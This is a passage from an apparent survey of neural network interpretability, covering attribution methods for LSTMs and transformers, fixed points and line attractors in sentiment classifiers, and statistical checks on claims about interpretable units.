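| Male, female | 58.6 | 94.6 |
| Female, male | 37.0 | 88.8 |
| Female, female | 1.2 | 84.6 |

The part of the prediction attributed to the biases favoured "he" in every sentence of both sets. Mentioning two women was enough to overcome this, but mentioning two stereotypically female jobs usually was not. In this case the default matches word frequency in the training text, where "he" was nearly four times as common as "she". The output layer's bias is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", which alone multiplies the odds of "he" over "she" by about 5. Later ablations of French LSTMs by Sukumaran and colleagues also pointed to a masculine default.

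### Choices built into the rules

Murdoch and colleagues found that their scores improved if a bias always came first in the averaging. Jumelet and colleagues had done the same, and noticed only after review how much it mattered. In the tanh example, if the 0.5 were a bias and always came first, its share would be 0.462 instead of 0.303. With biases first, the last column of the agreement table would read 14.8, 14.3, 82.7 and 81.0. Jumelet and colleagues say that their conclusions did not change, and the biases' share is almost the same in both versions. But without the biases, a singular subject favours the singular verb in only one of the two versions.

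Interactions between words are a similar problem. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that contextual decomposition is only an approximation, and that one source of error is how it divides credit between a phrase and its interactions with other words.

The gate rule matters even more. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) tried alternatives that give the gate half of the relevance, or a share proportional to its value, $z_g/(z_g+z_s)$, where $z_g$ is the gate and $z_s$ the signal. The proportional rule can produce strange shares when the signal is negative. For example, a gate of 0.5 and a signal of −0.4 receive 5 and −4 times the relevance.

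They compared the rules on a task with a known answer. They trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single hidden unit, to read a sequence in which two numbers were marked by their position in the input vector and to output the first minus the second. A good method's scores should correlate perfectly with the first number and perfectly negatively with the second, and should give no relevance to the other steps. The last column of the table comes from a separate test that removed up to three words from each correctly classified SST sentence. In that column, 0 is the effect of removing random words and 100 is the effect of removing the words whose blanking most reduces the probability of the true class.

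| Method | Correlation with first number (%) | Correlation with second number (%) | Relevance on the two numbers (%) | Word removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, all to signal | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 | 97 |
| Relevance, half to gate | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 | −3 |
| Relevance, proportional | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 | 15 |
| Gradient times input | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 | 66 |
| Contextual decomposition | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 | 92 |
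| Blanking (change in score) | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 | 96 |

Contextual decomposition and blanking were almost perfect when the network added the two numbers. Subtraction is harder because the network has to remember which number came first. Arras and colleagues suggest that blanking fails on subtraction because the network never saw a sequence with only one number in training, and that contextual decomposition fails because splitting a nearly saturated gate is inaccurate. Contextual decomposition may also fail because the network can recognise the second number only by combining it with its memory of the first, and the method leaves such combinations out of both numbers' shares.

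### What each test rewards

The arithmetic task favors methods that divide a sum correctly, and its simple relation between input and output suits gradients, which did much worse on sentences. Word removal instead favors methods that predict the effect of removing words, so blanking is bound to do well.

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, tested explanation methods in two ways that don't require removing words. For the hybrid documents, they joined ten random sentences from different texts and had a network classify the result. A method scored a point if the word it rated most relevant came from a text of the predicted class. For agreement, they trained an LSTM to predict verb number, as Linzen and colleagues had, and a method scored a point if the word it rated most relevant was the subject.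 The table gives the percentage of points each method scored on their LSTMs, with agreement scored only where the network was right.

| Method | Yelp reviews | Newsgroup posts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, all to signal | 91 | 79 | 86 |
| Cell decomposition | 92 | 77 | 86 |
| Sampling short extracts | 93 | 83 | 67 |
| Blanking one word | 74 | 60 | 86 |
| Gradient times input | 81 | 59 | 73 |
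| Length of the gradient | 67 | 25 | 63 |
| Random word | 70 | 22 | 27 |

The third method feeds the network extracts of up to six words and fits a linear model to the network's outputs. It did best on hybrid documents, where one informative word is enough, but it can't detect a dependency longer than an extract. On agreement, it barely beat the baseline of always choosing the word before the verb, which scored 66.

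Cell decomposition, an earlier method by Murdoch and Szlam, tracks how much of the cell state at each word remains after the later forget gates. It did well here, but Murdoch and colleagues gave it a score of 0 on phrases that disagree with the whole review. Both results can be true because a method can find the most important word and still give most other words scores with the wrong sign.

The agreement test assumes that the network relies on the subject. Poerner and colleagues give "few if any events in history" as an exception, since "few" already signals a plural. The default that Jumelet and colleagues describe is a more general exception. If a network chooses singular verbs partly because of its biases, an accurate method may show that no word matters much, and the test will penalise the method whenever the word it ranks highest isn't the subject.

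Relevance propagation with the signal-only rule is the only method that ranks near the top in all of these tests. In an earlier sentiment experiment by Ancona and colleagues, relevance propagation ranked behind gradients and blanking. Poerner and colleagues note that that experiment treated the LSTM's gates differently.

### The same choices in transformers

Transformers also multiply quantities that both depend on the text, such as an attention head's values and the attention weights computed from its queries and keys. If $z = ab$ and each factor's score is its gradient times its value, the scores add up to $ab + ab = 2z$ instead of $z$. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) describes this problem for matrix products and corrects it by rescaling the scores.

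Later methods differ mainly in how they treat the attention weights. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that one family holds them fixed and passes relevance only through the values, much as the LSTM rule gives no relevance to the gates. AttnLRP also passes relevance back through the attention weights to the queries and keys. It gives each factor of a product half of the relevance (*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, 2025).

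In the circuit that Gao and colleagues traced for closing a quotation, treating attention weights as fixed would assign all of the attention head's relevance to the neuron that records the type of quote. AttnLRP's rule can also credit the neuron that lets the head find the opening token.

Current work often mixes the rules. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the method from *RelP*, which scores a component by multiplying the difference in its activation between two inputs by a gradient computed with relevance rules. The method holds the attention pattern fixed but halves the gradients at the products in gated feed-forward layers. The half rule did badly in the LSTM tests, but that result may not apply to gated feed-forward layers, because in the LSTMs the rule sent relevance into gates at every step of a sequence. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines rules for elementary operations,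 so researchers don't need a new rule for each new type of layer.

Tests have developed along with the rules. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) compares AttnLRP with another decomposition method on a new agreement dataset, built from real sentences because most existing datasets use short templates. Testing on such a dataset still requires assuming that a model relies on the words annotated as evidence.

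Researchers now use these methods to score a model's components as well as its input words. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) extends Murdoch and colleagues' method to transformers and uses it to find circuits. *CRANE* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to score individual feed-forward neurons by their relevance to output in a given language. It adds up each neuron's scores over all the tokens of a text.

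## Finding fixed points and line attractors

Attribution explains one prediction on one text. But a recurrent network applies the same update rule at every step of every text, so an analyst can also study the rule itself: which states it leaves in place, which it pulls back towards them, and how long the effect of a word lasts. A rule that turns each state into the next is a dynamical system, and we can write it as

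$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

A fixed point for an input $x$ is a state $h^*$ with $F(h^*, x) = h^*$, so the network stays there while the input stays the same. It is stable if nearby states move towards it, and unstable if some move away. For an LSTM, the state in this equation is $h$ and $c$ together, because the next step depends on both.

### Counting around a fixed point

In the 1990s, connectionists applied this idea to $a^nb^n$, the language on which Weiss and colleagues later tested LSTMs and GRUs. Wiles and Elman (1995) studied a recurrent network on this task in *Learning to count without a counter*. Rodriguez and Wiles describe the result as a counter that resembles those theorists had built by hand, with some novelties. Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999) showed that a simple recurrent network can learn the language by counting up and down. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free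 and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* extended this to tasks in which the network also copies and stores its count.

A tanh unit can't keep adding 1, but a network can count by moving closer to a fixed point and then away again. Let $x$ be the state's distance from a fixed point, starting at 1. Suppose that each a multiplies $x$ by −0.5 and each b multiplies it by −2. The string `aaabbb` then gives:

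| Character | x after |
|---|---|
| a | −0.5 |
| a | 0.25 |
| a | −0.125 |
| b | 0.25 |
| b | −0.5 |
| b | 1 |

The state returns to 1 exactly when the b's match the a's, so a threshold at 0.5 detects the end of the string. The minus signs make the state jump from one side of the fixed point to the other.

This kind of counter needs precision. After 20 a's, the state's distance from the fixed point is a millionth of its starting value, and the b's magnify any error along with the count. The factors for a and b must also cancel. If each b multiplies by −1.98 instead of −2, the final value falls below 0.5 at about 70 a's, and the network misses the end of the string.

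In a trained network, the two inputs usually have different fixed points, so the first b must also move the state from one region to the other. Bodén and Blair trained networks to predict sequences that require a stack-like memory and found two main kinds of solution. One was a damped oscillation around fixed points, as with the a's above, and the other was a pair of entangled spirals.

### Searching for states that barely move

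A researcher can find the fixed points of a network with two hidden units by plotting its states, but larger networks need a search. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) provided a general search method. Running a network until it settles finds only stable fixed points and misses saddle points, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others. Saddle points often determine how the network moves between memories.

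Their method defines a quantity that is zero at a fixed point of any kind. They worked with networks in continuous time, but the method carries over to networks that move in steps, where the quantity is

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|F(h, x) - h\|^2$$

The analyst runs the trained network on typical inputs and picks several hundred of the states it visits as starting points. From each one, an optimiser changes the state to make $q$ as small as possible, while the weights and $x$ stay fixed, with $x$ often set to zero. Different starting points can lead to different solutions. If $q$ reaches zero, the state is a fixed point. If $q$ is very small but not zero, it is a slow point, which the network leaves so gradually that it may act as a fixed point for the length of a task.

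Sussillo and Barak tried this on a network of 1,000 units that had to remember three bits, each set to +1 or −1 by the latest pulse on its own input. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits. Another 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the last two each had four unstable directions. To see how a saddle affected the network's state, they gave the network a pulse that should flip one bit and varied its size. Larger pulses brought the state closer to the saddle, until a large enough pulse made it cross to the other memory.

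A second network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses, so it needed to hold two numbers. The search found a plane of slow points with only two true fixed points on it. States on the plane drifted when Sussillo and Barak ran the network for 1,000 seconds, but hardly moved during a normal trial of about 30 seconds. A search for exact fixed points would have found two isolated points and missed the plane that stores the two numbers.

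### Eigenvalues and the length of a memory

Once the analyst has a fixed point, the next step is to find out what happens to a small displacement from it. Let $\Delta h_t = h_t - h^*$, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives $J_{ij} = \partial F_i / \partial h_j$ at the fixed point. For small displacements,

$$\Delta h_t \approx J\,\Delta h_{t-1}$$

An eigenvector of $J$ is a direction that $J$ only rescales, by a factor $\lambda$, its eigenvalue. After $k$ steps, a displacement in that direction has shrunk or grown by $\lambda^k$. Setting $|\lambda|^k$ equal to $e^{-k/\tau}$ gives the time constant

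$$\tau = -\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}$$

which is the number of steps after which 37 per cent of the displacement remains.

| λ | Time constant (steps) | Left after 10 steps | Left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 99% | 90% |

An eigenvalue with magnitude above 1 means the displacement grows. As the displacement shrinks or grows, it rotates if the eigenvalue is complex and alternates in sign if the eigenvalue is negative. In the example of a's and b's, the eigenvalues are −0.5 and −2. For a single LSTM cell whose gates and candidate do not depend on its own value, the eigenvalue is the forget gate.

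Eigenvalues can reveal a memory that no unit has alone. Take two units with

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.39 \\ 0.39 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each unit keeps only 60 per cent of its own value at each step, which alone would give a time constant of about two steps. Together, the two units have eigenvalues of 0.99 along (1, 1) and 0.21 along (1, −1), so their sum decays with a time constant of about 100 steps, while their difference disappears almost at once. If a word raises the first unit by 1, both units are about 0.45 above their resting values ten steps later. Ablating either unit would leave the other with a time constant of about two steps.

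A line attractor is a line of fixed or slow points, with an eigenvalue close to 1 along the line and smaller eigenvalues in every other direction. After a disturbance, the state quickly returns to the line and stays where it lands, so its position along the line can store a running total. The bracket counter described earlier is a line attractor that lies along one cell's axis. The cell's forget gate of $\sigma(10)$ gives it a time constant of about 22,000 steps.

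### A running total of sentiment

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied this method to networks that classified reviews as positive or negative. They trained four architectures (plain recurrent networks, GRUs, LSTMs and a simpler gated design called the update-gate network) on the Yelp, IMDB and SST datasets. Unlike the language model with the sentiment neuron, these networks learned from labels.

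Plots of individual LSTM units over a review seemed hard to interpret, but the first two or three principal components captured about 90 per cent of the variance in the hidden states over 1,000 Yelp reviews. Activity in an untrained LSTM spread over many more dimensions, so the low dimensionality came from training. When the researchers removed the input, the hidden state almost stopped changing within a few steps.

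They then searched from many of the visited states and kept about 500 points at which the mean squared change per unit was below $10^{-8}$. At that speed, a unit would typically drift by less than 0.02 over a 175-word review, the average length in the Yelp data. The points lay along a curve aligned with the weights that read out the prediction.

At these points the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. After 175 words, a displacement along the slowest direction keeps about 84 per cent of its size, and a displacement along either of the next two keeps about 17 per cent. Displacements along nearly all the other directions faded much faster.

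The lasting effect of a word depends on two vectors. If $J^{\text{inp}}x$ is the immediate change that a word $x$ causes in the state, the part that remains is approximately

$$r\,(\ell \cdot J^{\text{inp}}x)$$

where $\ell$ and $r$ are the left and right eigenvectors for the slowest direction. The product with $\ell$ determines how much of the change the network keeps, and $r$ is the direction in which it keeps it. Positive and negative words gave products of opposite sign at every point along the line, and neutral words gave products near zero. The vector $r$ pointed along the line. Each favourable word therefore moves the state one way along the line, each unfavourable word moves it the other way, and the classifier reads the final position.

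Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that in nearly all cases these networks were mostly counting positive and negative words. The test accuracies, in per cent, fit that conclusion:

| Model | Yelp | IMDB | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts only | 93.37 | 88.53 | 79.74 |
| Plain network | 92.96 | 87.08 | 78.09 |
| Update-gate network | 95.67 | 87.96 | 77.74 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 86.86 | 80.25 |
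| LSTM | 95.05 | 86.93 | 80.09 |

On IMDB, a linear classifier on word counts beat all four networks. A running total is enough to do well at this task, so it is less surprising that very different architectures all developed one. The plain network on Yelp was a partial exception, as its state had an unstable oscillation.

The linear approximation predicted the next state to within about 10 per cent, but when the researchers ran it over a whole review, the errors accumulated and it classified much worse than the LSTM. It is therefore better for explaining what a word does at a given moment than for predicting the state at the end of a long review.

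### How "not" changes the next word

On Yelp, the gated networks beat word counts by about two points. A running total can't explain that advantage, because if every word adds a fixed amount, "not good" and "good not" have the same total. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of the Yelp reviews, and the accuracy of their gated networks fell by about four points, to a level close to that of word counts. Word order therefore accounted for most of the advantage.

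They first trained a GRU on a toy language in which ordinary words had values from −2 to 2, "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the sign of the next four. The network still had a line attractor. Ordinary words pushed the state along the line, while "extremely" and "not" pushed it off the line, into regions where the same word has a different effect. This is possible because the gates let the current state multiply the input.

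A simplified version of their equation shows how the effect wears off. Let $m$ be the distance that "not" pushes the state off the line, and suppose "good" adds $1 - 2m$ to the output. "Good" then adds 1 on the line, where $m = 0$, and subtracts 1 right after "not", where $m = 1$. If $m$ decays with a time constant of 4.3 words, it falls to 0.79, 0.63 and 0.50 over the next three words, where "good" would add −0.58, −0.26 and 0. The negation therefore lasts about three words.

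For real reviews, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo had no list of modifiers, so they looked for words after which the input matrix $J^{\text{inp}}$ changed most. Among the 10,000 most common words, they found "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", as well as less obvious ones such as "zero", "two" and "poisoning". The states after these words lay almost entirely in a plane, with two directions capturing 96.2 per cent of the variance. The mean time constants were 2.6 words in one direction and 4.3 in the other.

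This plane did not appear in the top two principal components of the hidden states. Modifiers are rare and their effects are brief, so they add little to the overall variance.

To test whether the network used the plane, the researchers also removed it from the hidden state at every step. The network stopped handling modifiers but still added up the sentiment of individual words. The trained starting state lay off the line and acted like the word "extremely", so the network gave extra weight to the first words of a review. Removing the plane from the starting state alone lowered accuracy by 0.17 points, or 68 test reviews, while removing a random plane had no effect. This control is probably weak for the same reason as the random directions in the transformer studies of sentiment.

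Finally, they built the explanation into the word-count classifier by adding weights that switched on after a modifier and then decayed, along with similar weights for the start and end of a review. The classifier's Yelp accuracy rose from 93.57 to 95.63 per cent, recovering about 90 per cent of the GRU's advantage. This is strong evidence that the explanation covers most of what the GRU does beyond counting words. The plain network showed no clear plane of this kind and did worse than the original word-count classifier.

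### Triangles, planes and squares

A line attractor can hold one running total, so a network with more classes should need an attractor with more dimensions. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) studied how the attractor's shape depends on the task.

| Task | Shape formed by the slow points | What the network tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | Line | One relative score |
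| Three topics | Triangle | Two relative scores |
| Four topics | Tetrahedron | Three relative scores |
| Three or five star ratings | Plane | Sentiment and its intensity |
| Two independent emotion labels | Square | One total for each label |

Three topics need only two dimensions because the output depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same amount to the scores for sport, business and science doesn't change the probabilities, so the network can discard the overall amount of evidence. In general, $N$ exclusive classes need $N - 1$ dimensions, and Aitken and colleagues confirmed this on artificial languages with up to ten classes. In a network trained on news articles, "football" pushed the state towards the sport corner of the triangle, and most words hardly moved it. When labels are independent, as when a comment can express both admiration and approval, the amount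 of evidence for each label matters, so the network needs one dimension per label.

Surprisingly, the networks used two dimensions for star ratings, even though ratings from one to five could lie on a single line. They did so because "horrible" had a different effect from several uses of "poor". The second dimension roughly separates strong words from mild ones, and a word such as "okay" counts as evidence for a middling rating.

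Aitken and colleagues could predict the attractor's number of dimensions from the dataset alone, by counting how often each word occurred in each class and measuring how many dimensions were needed to describe the counts. The attractor's shape therefore depends largely on the dataset. It also depends on training settings, since a strong penalty on the size of the weights reduced the number of dimensions. For the emotion labels, the researchers had to balance the number of examples per class to obtain the expected shape.

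### The same dynamics in different coordinates

The sentiment networks had similar attractors despite their different architectures, but 12 combinations are a small sample. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) tested whether this similarity holds across a much larger sample. They combined four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty, and trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starting points, for 2,880 networks per task. The tasks, taken from neuroscience, were remembering three bits, producing a sine wave of a given frequency, and adding up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other.

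They compared the networks' hidden states directly with SVCCA, the method that Bau and colleagues used to match directions between translation models. By this measure, networks clustered by architecture and activation function. For the three-bit task, they also reduced each network to a graph, with its fixed points as nodes and the chance of moving from one to another as edges. These graphs were very similar across all the architectures.

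Networks of every architecture trained to add up a signal had an approximate line attractor. Plain networks stored the total along a single direction, while gated networks spread it over several directions with eigenvalues near 1.

The graphs may match less closely than they appear to, because the researchers discarded networks with an unusual number of fixed points (fewer than 10 per cent of the total). A high SVCCA score also does not show that two networks compute the same thing. In one example, the correlation was higher between the states of an untrained and a trained network than between those of two trained networks with different activation functions.

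It makes sense that fixed points agree better than hidden states. Suppose one network's state is always a rotated copy of another's, $h' = Qh$. Their units then have different values at every step, but if the Jacobian at a fixed point of the first network is $J$, the Jacobian at the matching fixed point of the second is $QJQ^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues. The number of fixed points, their stability and their time constants are therefore the same in both networks.

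For the same reason, eigenvalues can't show whether a memory is local or distributed, but the entries of $r$ can. If one entry is much larger than the rest, the line lies along one unit, as it would if the sentiment neuron were a line attractor. If many entries are of similar size, no single unit stands out. Radford and colleagues did not analyse the dynamics of their model, so whether their neuron is a line attractor remains untested.

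### Fixed points without a fixed input

Fixed points depend on the input, which changes at every step of a text. The sentiment studies found their fixed points with the input set to zero, so these points describe how the network behaves without input. This worked because most words in a review barely move the state and the average word vector was very close to zero. Maheswaranathan and colleagues got the same results when they linearised around that average.

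Searching for fixed points with zero input could easily mislead for other networks. In the $a^nb^n$ example, the fixed point that matters is stable when the input is a and unstable when it is b, so an analysis with zero input would describe neither half of the count. Sussillo and Barak avoided this problem in a network that produced sine waves by holding the input at the value for each frequency and repeating the search for each value. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words would have a different set of fixed points for every word.

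Each network in these studies also learned a single task. Aitken and colleagues expect that language modelling and translation require more than adding up evidence, though that may be part of what such networks do. Most later uses have also been in classification. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) and *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) draw on the line and simplex results to study intent detection, the task of deciding what a user wants from a request.

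The LSTM language model in which Lakretz and colleagues found the number units would be a good test. A number unit has to hold one of two values until the verb, which is more like the three-bit network's task than keeping a running total. The model could store these values as two stable points, which would pull the state back after a small disturbance from an intervening noun, or on a line of slow points, where small disturbances would add up. With stable points, every eigenvalue at the stored state would be clearly below 1, whereas with a line, one eigenvalue would be close to 1. The forget gates near 1 that Lakretz and colleagues observed suggest a line, but they didn't compute the eigenvalues, which would have to be calculated separately for words such as "near", "the" and "cars".

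## Judging whether an interpretable unit is typical and whether it matters

Most of the units in the studies above appear there because someone found them interesting. A quote cell may be one of many in its network or the only one, and the network may depend on it or do almost as well without it. To judge a claim that a unit tracks X, we need to know how many units the researchers searched, how often the unit is active when X is absent, and whether removing it harms the network's performance more than removing other units does.

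### The size of the search

In a 2015 blog post, Karpathy estimated that about 5 per cent of the cells in his models had learned something interesting and interpretable, which would be about 35 cells in the 700-cell network that he and colleagues trained on *War and Peace*. He based the estimate on his own reading of coloured text. He did not say how many cells he had looked at or what made a cell count as interpretable, and he called many of his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy". His examples from a model of Wikipedia included a cell that was on inside web addresses and another whose value changed steadily between the double square brackets that mark a link.

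The share of units judged interpretable depends on the reader's standard. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez judged about 40 of their 256 units (about 16 per cent) meaningful, although their network was also different.

Whether a unit seems interpretable also depends on how readily people see patterns. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) had two annotators look for a common pattern in sets of ten sentences. Some sets came from a unit's strongest activations and others were drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 4 of the 29 random sets, and one of the two found a pattern in another 11, so on average each annotator saw a pattern in about a third of the random sets. A reader is probably less likely to follow a property through a page of coloured text by chance, but Karpathy gave no such baseline. A researcher could measure one by mixing in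 pages with the colours shifted a few hundred characters along the text and counting how many of those the reader accepts.

Numerical searches have the same problem. Suppose an analyst tests all 4,096 units of a network the size of the sentiment model and accepts any whose link with a property has a p-value below 0.001. If no unit is related to the property, about four will still pass by chance (4,096 × 0.001), and the chance that at least one passes is about 98 per cent if the units are independent. Testing 20 such properties gives about 82 false hits. Dividing a threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests (0.05 / 4,096 ≈ 0.000012 for one property) keeps the chance of any false hit at 5 per cent or less.

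That correction only works if the p-values are right, and on text they usually aren't. A character is nearly always inside a quotation if the one before it was, so 10,000 characters with 20 quotations contain far fewer than 10,000 independent observations. Many cells also change slowly, and two slowly changing series often correlate by chance. A better test shifts the labels along the text by a random distance, wrapping round at the end, and records the best score that any unit reaches against the shifted labels. After 1,000 repetitions, the analyst accepts the real best unit only if its score on the original labels beats nearly all of the recorded scores. Because each repetition searches every unit, the test also corrects for the number of units searched.

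Choosing the best-scoring unit from many tends to overstate its accuracy, even if the unit has a real link to the property. If 100 units each classify 60 per cent of reviews correctly and their errors are independent, the best of them will typically score about 69 per cent on a sample of 200 reviews, but it will still average 60 per cent on new reviews. The reported score should therefore come from text that was not used to choose the unit or its threshold.

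### False alarms and missed cases

Suppose a quote cell is on for 95 per cent of quoted characters and for only 2 per cent of the others. In a text of 10,000 characters, 5 per cent of them quoted, this gives:

| | Cell on | Cell off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Not quoted | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |

The cell's recall, the share of quoted characters it catches, is 95 per cent. Its precision, the share of its "on" characters that are quoted, is 475 out of 665, or 71 per cent. In general, if $r$ is the recall, $a$ the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ the share of the text that has the property,

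$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + a(1-\pi)}$$

The same cell's precision rises to 94 per cent in a novel that is one quarter dialogue and falls to 19 per cent in a report that is 0.5 per cent quotation. A claim about a unit should therefore give the recall, the false-alarm rate and the share of the text that has the property. Overall accuracy is much less useful, because this cell is right on 97.9 per cent of characters, but a cell that never switched on would be right on 95 per cent.

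The same unit can score high on one measure of selectivity and low on another. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compared several measures on AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The table shows the results for one unit that looks like a Monarch butterfly detector.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the 60 most activating images that show Monarchs | 98% |
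| Class selectivity (1 means active for one category only) | 0.92 |
| Recall minus false-alarm rate, at the best threshold | 0.82 |
| Share of images above that threshold that show something else | over 99% |
| Share of all Monarch images among the top 60 | 5% |

The unit is a worse detector than the nearly perfect one the first two rows suggest. It did not activate at all on 72 of the 1,241 Monarch images, and any threshold low enough to catch most Monarchs also let in many other images. Only about one image in 580 showed a Monarch, so a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would produce about 72,000 wrong images. Gale and colleagues suggest that the unit responds to some unknown visual property that is more common in Monarchs than elsewhere.

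Lists of a unit's top examples, such as the five contexts that Kementchedjhieva and Lopez used, correspond to the first row of this table, so they don't show the cases the unit misses.

Gale and colleagues propose a fairly modest standard for a detector. At some threshold, the unit should respond to more than half of the category's members, and more than half of the items it responds to should belong to the category. The invented quote cell meets this standard. None of the AlexNet units they examined came close to the selectivity that earlier work had found in small recurrent networks trained to recall lists of words, where some units responded only to a single letter.

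They note that no one had applied these measures to the larger LSTMs in which quote, sentiment and number units had been reported. Some studies of recurrent models do give comparable figures, such as the F1 scores of Hahn and Baroni's word-end units, but word ends are common in text, so high precision is much easier to reach for them than for one butterfly category among 1,000.

### Top examples from more than one dataset

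The other weakness of top examples is that they depend on the text the analyst searches. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the vector that the last layer of BERT, an early transformer, produces for a whole sentence. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated unit 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they began with dates, and in novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. An analyst who searched only the Quora questions would have concluded that the unit responds to songs.

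Across four datasets, the units examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. Both annotators found a pattern in the top sentences for 80 per cent of the units, but also for 82 per cent of random directions, which are sums of all the units with arbitrary weights.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how the vectors are arranged. BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours that share a topic or form. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the neighbourhood furthest along a direction changes with the dataset. A clear theme among a unit's top examples is therefore weak evidence about the unit unless the top examples for random directions have less clear themes.

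Some patterns did hold up across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted how often a word became steadily more or less frequent as a unit's activation rose. This happened for 27.0 per cent of the pairs of units and words in the novels and 22.7 per cent in one of the Wikipedia datasets. In 5.9 per cent of pairs, the frequency changed steadily in the same direction in both datasets, about twice what we would expect if the patterns in the two datasets were unrelated.

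One could test the label of a quote cell in a recurrent model on a second kind of text, such as source code with string literals, if the model's training text also included code. If a character model was trained on only one novel, other kinds of text are unlike its training data, so a failure there could be due to either the unfamiliar input or a wrong label.

### Whether selective units matter more

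A unit that passes these checks tracks its property, but the network may not need it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the more selective units of image classifiers are also the more important ones. They computed each unit's class selectivity,

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average on all the other classes. A unit that is three times as active on cats as on everything else scores 0.5. They then set each unit to zero and measured the increase in the test loss.

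In a small network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In a network for small photographs it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this effect came from the early layers. The later layers showed no relationship, and neither did a large network trained on ImageNet. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may give a misleading picture of how a network works.

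Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy over all classes hides large losses in particular classes. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A unit's selectivity correlated with the largest drop its removal caused in any one class, though *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation of only about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, and many were unimportant.

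The largest of 365 drops in class accuracy can be sizeable by chance alone. Zhou and colleagues had 200 test images per class. If removing a unit randomly changed 5 per cent of the answers from right to wrong and another 5 per cent from wrong to right, the worst class would still lose about 6 or 7 points. A drop of 23 points is well beyond that, and the affected classes make sense for a bed unit. A drop of 10 points in a class with no obvious link to the unit is less convincing.

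There are several reasons to expect recurrent networks to give different results:

- Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for whole classes and say that their results may not extend to selectivity for features. A quote cell tracks a feature of the input, and "inside a quotation" is not one of the answers a language model has to give.
- An image classifier receives the whole picture at once. An LSTM has to carry a fact such as the subject's number through many steps, and its gates can protect one cell's value without affecting the others.
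- Gale and colleagues cite a proposal that networks develop highly selective units when they have to hold several items in memory together, because overlapping patterns would blend into one another. In the small recurrent networks behind this proposal, such units appeared after training on lists of words but not after training on one word at a time.

Part of the difference also comes from how researchers chose their units. Lakretz and colleagues found the number units by ablating every unit and keeping those whose removal did the most damage, so these units were bound to be important. Morcos and colleagues instead measured how selective units were, then tested whether the more selective ones mattered more. The nearest recurrent equivalent is Dalvi and colleagues' comparison in translation models, where erasing the units that best predicted grammatical labels did less harm than erasing those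 that recurred across separately trained models. This is closer to Morcos and colleagues' result for image models than the number units would suggest.

### What ablating one unit misses and exaggerates

The easy agreement sentences showed that an ablation can miss a unit when other units carry the same information. Whether it misses the unit also depends on what the analyst measures. Suppose two cells, A and B, are both 1 inside quotations, and the log odds of a closing mark at the end of a quoted sentence are $-1 + 4A + 4B$.

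| Cells left intact | Log odds | Probability of a closing mark |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 99.9% |
| Either one | 3 | 95.3% |
| Neither | −1 | 26.9% |

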